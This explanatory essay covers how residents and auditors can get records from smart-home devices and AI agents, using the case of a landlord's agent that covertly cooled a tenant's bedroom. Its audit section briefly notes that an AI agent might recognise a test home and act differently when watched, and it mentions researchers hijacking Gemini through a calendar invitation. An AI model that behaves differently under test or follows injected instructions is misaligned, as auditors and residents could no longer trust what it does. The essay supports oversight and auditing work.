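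The landlord gave the agent a standing instruction without telling the tenant. That meets the second condition for covert manipulation, because she slept through each change and didn't know an agent controlled her heating. The first condition, an intention to affect her, is harder to establish, because his instruction concerned unused rooms and his energy bill.

Two facts count against him. He had recently asked for a higher rent, which gave him a possible reason to want her to leave, and when she texted him after the second cold night, he blamed the boiler. But neither the hub nor the provider has any record of him looking at what the agent was doing, and the boiler really was about to fail, so he was probably careless and mistaken.

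The auditor therefore reports that the landlord, through his agent, covertly cooled an occupied bedroom on four nights and exceeded his authority, but the evidence doesn't establish manipulation. If a message showed that he knew about the cooling and let it continue to drive her out, the auditor would find manipulation from the day he learned of it, even though his original instruction was innocent. If he leaves the instruction in place after reading the report, the tenant will know why her room is cold and can take it up with him as an ordinary heating dispute.

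## Rights to the records, and audits by outsiders

The auditor could explain the cold bedroom partly because the landlord let the provider release the agent's records. If he had refused, the tenant would have needed a legal right to them. Whether she would have had that right depends on where the flat is, which company holds each record, and whether the law treats her as a user of devices she doesn't own.

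### The EU's Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A company that holds the data must provide it on request, free of charge and without undue delay. The data must be machine-readable and include the times and other details needed to interpret it. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also make their data easily accessible by default, though the Act exempts most small manufacturers from this requirement.

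A user is someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it for a time, or receives a digital service linked to it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026), which is guidance and not the Commission's official position, interprets this definition as requiring a stable right, such as ownership or a lease. Someone who hires a car for two weeks is a user, and so is the hire company that owns it. An airline passenger isn't a user of the plane, because a ticket gives no right over the plane.

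The tenant is like the woman with the hire car if her tenancy covers the thermostat, as it probably does when a flat is let with its heating. A hotel guest seems closer to the airline passenger. A partner who moved in without a contract is also in a weak position. Freshfields, a law firm, concluded from an earlier edition of the guidance that a daughter who casually uses her mother's car wouldn't typically be a user unless they had an agreement, even an unwritten one.

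The right covers raw readings and readings processed just enough to be usable. The tenant could therefore ask for the bedroom's temperature readings, changes to the thermostat's target and the motion sensor's events. The Act also covers virtual assistants, but only the data produced when a user interacts with a product through one. It is unclear whether this includes a command the agent sent at 03:12 under the landlord's earlier instruction.

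The Act excludes information that a company's complex software infers from the readings. In the flat, the motion sensor's record of no movement is a reading, but "the room is empty" is an inference, which the agent's provider could refuse to disclose. The raw data would still have shown that the target dropped only after an hour without movement. The auditor could have worked out the likely cause from that, though with less confidence than from the provider's records.

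Camera footage is harder to classify. According to the Commission's guidance, makers of ordinary digital cameras must share event logs and light levels but in principle not the pictures, because the Act excludes creative content. Pictures used as sensor readings, such as those from a car's collision-warning camera, should be covered. Doorbell footage isn't creative, but people do watch it, so a company could argue either way.

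Some records may not be available from any company. If the landlord's hub stores everything locally and sends nothing to its maker, the maker has no data to give. Companies also don't have to keep data indefinitely. They should have a reasonable retention policy that leaves users time to exercise their rights, but the Act sets no minimum period.

The tenant can ask a company to send the data directly to an auditor, who may have to pay the company reasonable compensation. She can avoid this charge by requesting the data herself and passing it on. If the company refuses, she can complain to the authority in the country where she lives or go to court.

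### Whose name is on the command

The tenant most needs the field that identifies who sent the command, but this field is also personal data about her landlord. The Act lets a company give a user someone else's personal data only if EU data protection law provides a legal basis. She could argue that she has a legitimate interest in knowing who controls her bedroom heating at night, and that this outweighs his interest in withholding that information.

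A cautious company might instead send her only the data about herself, which the Act's preamble expressly permits. Under the preamble, each user of a shared product should also have access to "the data they generate". On a narrow reading, the tenant generated the motion events and the landlord generated the commands, so each would receive only half of the evidence.

A company could reduce the conflict by reporting the sender's role instead of a name. The auditor would have learned enough from "Administrator, through an agent". That would also identify the landlord, since the flat has only one administrator, but he has little reason to expect anonymity when controlling an occupied bedroom.

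The same rights could help an abuser. Suppose a man moves out after a separation but still co-owns the smart lock and the thermostat. As a co-owner he remains a user under the Act, which provides for continuous, real-time access to data where feasible. Data from the lock would show him when his former partner comes and goes. The legal-basis rule should prevent this, but only if the company realises that the data is about her. An automatic download linked to his old login is unlikely to include that check. Companies should therefore ask co-owners whether they still live at the address before sending them data about current use of the home.

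### Data-protection access requests

The tenant has a second right, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), that doesn't depend on owning or renting a device. She can ask any organisation that decides how to use her personal data to give her a copy and tell her why it uses the data and who receives it. The organisation normally has a month to reply, and can take two more if the request is complex.

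A resident can't obtain data that isn't about her, and a company may say that a thermostat's target temperature is about a room. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A command that cools a bedroom with one regular occupant is linked to that occupant by its effect. The argument would be weaker for a hallway that six people use.

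Two later rulings, both from 2023, also help the tenant. In the first, about a dental patient, the court held that people can obtain their records without giving a reason, even if they want evidence for a claim. In the second, a bank's customer wanted to know who had looked at his data. The court held that he could learn when and why they had looked, but not which employees had done so unless he needed their names to exercise his rights. By analogy, the tenant could ask when and why the agent read her motion sensor.

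The account is in the landlord's name, so the company may reply that it has no record of the tenant. She can send her tenancy agreement to show that she lives in the flat. A partner who shares a bedroom will find it harder to show that the records are about them, because the company can't tell which of the two people a motion sensor detected.

EU governments want to let organisations refuse more requests. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that they had agreed a negotiating position. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a request could count as excessive if the organisation shows "an abusive intention", for example where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A tenant who asks once for evidence is doing something very different, but a hostile landlord might still accuse her of abusive intention. The change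 isn't law, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would start only after the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

The table applies both EU rights to people who might want records from a home.

| Person | Data Act | GDPR access request |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant whose landlord holds the account | Probably, if the tenancy covers the devices | Yes, for data about her |
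| Hotel guest | Probably not | Yes, for data about the guest |
| Partner who neither owns nor rents the devices | Probably not, unless there is an agreement or she receives the service herself | Yes, if the company can separate her data from his |
| Survivor who has left, while her abuser keeps the devices and the account | Only if she still has a right to the devices | Yes, for data about her that still exists |
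| Abuser who has left but co-owns the devices | Yes, but data about the current resident needs a legal basis | Only for data about himself |

Neither right guarantees that a request will stay secret. Unlike California's law on removing an abuser's access, the Data Act's article on user access doesn't forbid a company to tell the account holder about a request. A survivor should therefore assume that her abuser could learn of hers.

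### Duties to keep a log

A right of access to records is useful only if the records exist. From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require connected products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including "access to or modification of data, services or functions", as quoted by the guide cyberresilienceact.eu. A remote change to a thermostat's target temperature seems to fit that description.

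The requirement includes an opt-out for the user. The next item on the Act's list requires products to let users easily and permanently remove all data and settings. Both provisions protect privacy, and the second helps a survivor clear an abuser's settings from a device. But in the flat, the landlord controls the system and could switch off the recording or erase it. To address this, manufacturers could show everyone in the home when recording is off and when it stopped.

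The EU's AI Act has stricter logging rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically throughout their life, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. National authorities can demand the logs, but the logging rules don't give residents that right.

Most home systems fall outside the high-risk class. An agent that adjusts a thermostat, a lamp and a speaker isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include AI safety components in the public supply of heating, gas, water and electricity, but a bedroom radiator isn't part of that supply. Some other systems in homes and buildings are covered, or might be:

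- Software that recognises people's emotions is on the list.
- Face recognition at a distance is too. A doorbell that compares every passer-by with stored faces might qualify, although its maker could dispute this.
- Software that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour is on the list, so an office system that did so through badges and motion sensors would probably count.
- An AI safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a gas boiler, can be high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

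The agent could therefore chill a tenant's bedroom every night without triggering the logging duty, while software that guessed her mood would trigger it even if it took no action. The Act was written mainly to address decisions about people's jobs, credit and liberty, and safety failures. Small physical changes at home don't fit well into either group.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

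| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act, access on request | 12 September 2025 | Unchanged |
| Data Act, products designed for access | 12 September 2026 | Unchanged |
| Cyber Resilience Act, recording of activity | 11 December 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI Act, logs for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, logs for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

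### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR's right of access after leaving the EU, but has no general equivalent of the Data Act. Since 2025, British law has stated that an organisation need only make a reasonable and proportionate search for the data a person requests. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 bans easily guessed default passwords and makes manufacturers disclose how long they will supply security updates, but it doesn't require a log.

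British courts have helped people who didn't own the devices. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court found that a man's use of security cameras and a doorbell breached data protection law and harassed his neighbour, who had no account with the manufacturer. English courts can also order a company that was mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to reveal who did it. The tenant might use such an order to find out whose login controlled her heating, but she would need a lawyer, and it would probably cost more than the dispute is worth.

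US federal law gives people no general right to see their personal data. California gives its residents that right against larger businesses, which normally have 45 days to reply. However, the law excludes "household data", meaning data about a group of people who live together and share devices. A woman living alone in a rented flat could probably still use the law, but a woman living with the partner she suspects might not be able to.

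An American tenant's best route may be a lawsuit, since each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. But she first needs enough evidence to sue, and the records must still exist by then. Sending the landlord and the companies a letter demanding that they preserve the records is cheap, but it also alerts the landlord that she is preparing a case.

### The cases against Ring and Verkada

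Regulators can obtain records that residents can't. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. According to its complaint, one employee viewed thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women in 2017, including cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. He stopped only after a colleague noticed. Ring couldn't tell how many other employees had done something similar, because it hadn't monitored who watched which videos.

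The FTC also alleged that intruders had compromised the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some intruders spoke through the cameras to insult children, proposition people sexually or threaten families, and some changed device settings. This part of the case comes closest to manipulation of a home, but the intruders made their presence obvious.

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete the videos it shouldn't have reviewed, along with any software derived from them. It also had to set up a privacy and security programme and have an outside assessor check the programme every two years for 20 years. In 2024, the FTC sent refunds to about 117,000 Ring customers. A lodger who had appeared in a customer's videos would have received money only if the customer shared it.

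Verkada sells cameras to schools, clinics and businesses. In March 2021, intruders used one of its support servers to get into more than 150,000 customer cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, Verkada learned of the breach only after the intruders told the media. The settlement again required a security programme and outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Verkada also paid $2.95 million, but for marketing emails that broke American spam law rather than for the breach, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

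Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. The cases are still good evidence that an outside body with legal powers can uncover things customers could not detect. Ring's missing records limited what anyone could learn afterwards, which shows why keeping logs matters.

The required assessments are less useful to residents. They examine whether a company's privacy or security programme works, and they go to the FTC, which doesn't routinely publish them. Neither order required an assessor to check whether an authorised user could secretly disturb someone else in the building.

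### What labels and certificates test

Product labels mostly deal with intruders. Several national schemes draw on the European standard EN 303 645, which covers topics including default passwords, software updates, secure communication and the deletion of personal data. Singapore's labelling scheme has four levels, and the highest requires an independent laboratory to try to break into the product. The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label that the Federal Communications Commission adopted in 2024, uses criteria from NIST. These include the product's ability to record information that helps detect a security incident.

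A thermostat could meet all these criteria and still let a landlord cool a tenant's bedroom without telling her. He has a valid password, the connection is secure and the software is up to date. None of the three schemes appears to test what an administrator can do to someone else in the home.

The Cyber Resilience Act classifies smart locks, security cameras, alarms and home assistants as "important" products. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they follow approved standards in full. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to test products. The notified body examines the design documents and sample products and checks how the manufacturer handles security flaws. Its certificate applies to a model and doesn't cover the settings in a particular flat.

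A test for covert action would be inexpensive to add. A laboratory could set up a product with one administrator and one ordinary resident in separate rooms. The administrator would change the temperature, play a sound at night, add a stored rule and connect an AI agent. The resident would then have ten minutes to find out, without the administrator's help, what had changed and who did it. The product's label could show how many of the four changes the resident found.

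### What an outside auditor would need

Auditing a real home requires cooperation from several parties, any of which can obstruct it. The table shows what the auditor would need in a case like the flat's.

| Need | Question it answers | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the devices | Do the dial, the app and the thermostat show the same target? | Landlord |
| Logs from companies' servers | Did any command bypass the hub? | Thermostat's maker, agent's provider |
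| Authority table | Did the sender have the right to give the command? | Landlord, if he withholds agreements |
| Software versions | Is the agent under test the one that ran on the cold nights? | Agent's provider |
| Unannounced tests | Does the agent behave the same when nobody expects a test? | Landlord, or a company through its terms of service |
| Freedom to publish | Could other tenants have the same problem? | Any company that requires confidentiality |

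Auditors need to test without notice because a company that knows the date can prepare. Volkswagen even programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, as American regulators revealed in 2015. An auditor of home devices could buy them in ordinary shops, register them under ordinary names and run them for months in test homes. An AI agent might still recognise a test home, so the auditor should make the sensor readings as realistic as possible.

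In certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, the manufacturer chooses the notified body and agrees with it where the tests will take place. The notified body may publish all or part of its evaluation report only if the manufacturer agrees. These terms are reasonable for product approval, since a manufacturer will share more if its designs stay private. But they make the report nearly useless to a resident, who will learn that the product passed without learning which weaknesses the tests exposed.

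An auditor who is free to publish can still give companies notice first. The researchers who hijacked Gemini through a calendar invitation told Google before publishing and gave it time to respond. An auditor could give companies 90 days to fix a fault and correct factual errors in the report, but no power to block it. The auditor should leave out residents' names and, until a fix exists, anything that would help someone copy an attack.

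### Cost and trade secrets

Thoroughly auditing every home would be far too expensive, but a small sample can reveal faults in a product. If a fault affects 5% of homes, an auditor who tests 60 randomly chosen ones has about a 95% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The cost would be spread over every unit sold. Sampling wouldn't detect a single landlord's abuse of a product that works as designed. To detect that, the resident needs her own records and someone to read them, so part of the money should go to tenants' advisers and technology-abuse clinics.

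Companies also object that their records would reveal trade secrets. The Data Act lets a company insist on confidentiality measures before it shares such data, and withhold the data if the user won't agree to them. The company may refuse outright only in exceptional cases, where it can show that sharing the data is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite these measures. It must give its reasons in writing and notify the authority, and the user can challenge the decision.

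EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group, wants to keep these exceptions from becoming blanket refusals. It proposes that companies offer a secure way to inspect the data instead, and that an independent body review refusals quickly. The Council of the EU is more concerned about leaks. Under its position, companies would disclose trade secrets only after both sides had taken all necessary steps to keep them confidential, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

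The objection has some force when an auditor wants a model's internal workings or a manufacturer's source code, but much less when the auditor wants a list of commands sent to one bedroom. The auditor in the flat identified the agent's mistake from its instructions, inputs and behaviour with a spare thermostat, without needing to know how the model worked inside.

### How long to keep the records

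Keeping records for longer is the most difficult issue, because the records that could expose manipulation can also help someone carry it out. A year of readings from a bedroom's motion sensor shows when a person sleeps, travels and has company. A landlord could study the readings, an abusive partner could use them to question the person about a late night, and a thief or the police could obtain them. Data protection law reflects this danger by requiring organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it.

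Deleting all records quickly also harms people. Victims often take weeks to suspect that anything is wrong, and an abuse survivor may be unable to ask for records until she has left. If companies delete them after ten days, a person who secretly changed the heating can avoid discovery by waiting.

A sensible compromise is to keep records of commands longer than motion readings and the words people speak to an agent, which are more revealing. Six months seems reasonable for commands, in line with the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems. A company could delete the motion readings and speech after 30 days unless a resident asks it to keep them. The GDPR already lets people ask an organisation to keep data about them that they need for a legal claim, even when the organisation no longer needs it. Few residents will know this, so the app should have a button for making the request that works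 without the administrator's permission.

An abuser could press the same button to preserve a record of his partner's movements, so the request should only stop the deletion. The company would still have to check that the law allowed it before giving anyone another person's readings, and a court or regulator could decide disputed cases. In the flat, a 30-day limit would have kept the motion readings for all fourteen nights, including the first two cold ones, before the tenant bought a thermometer.
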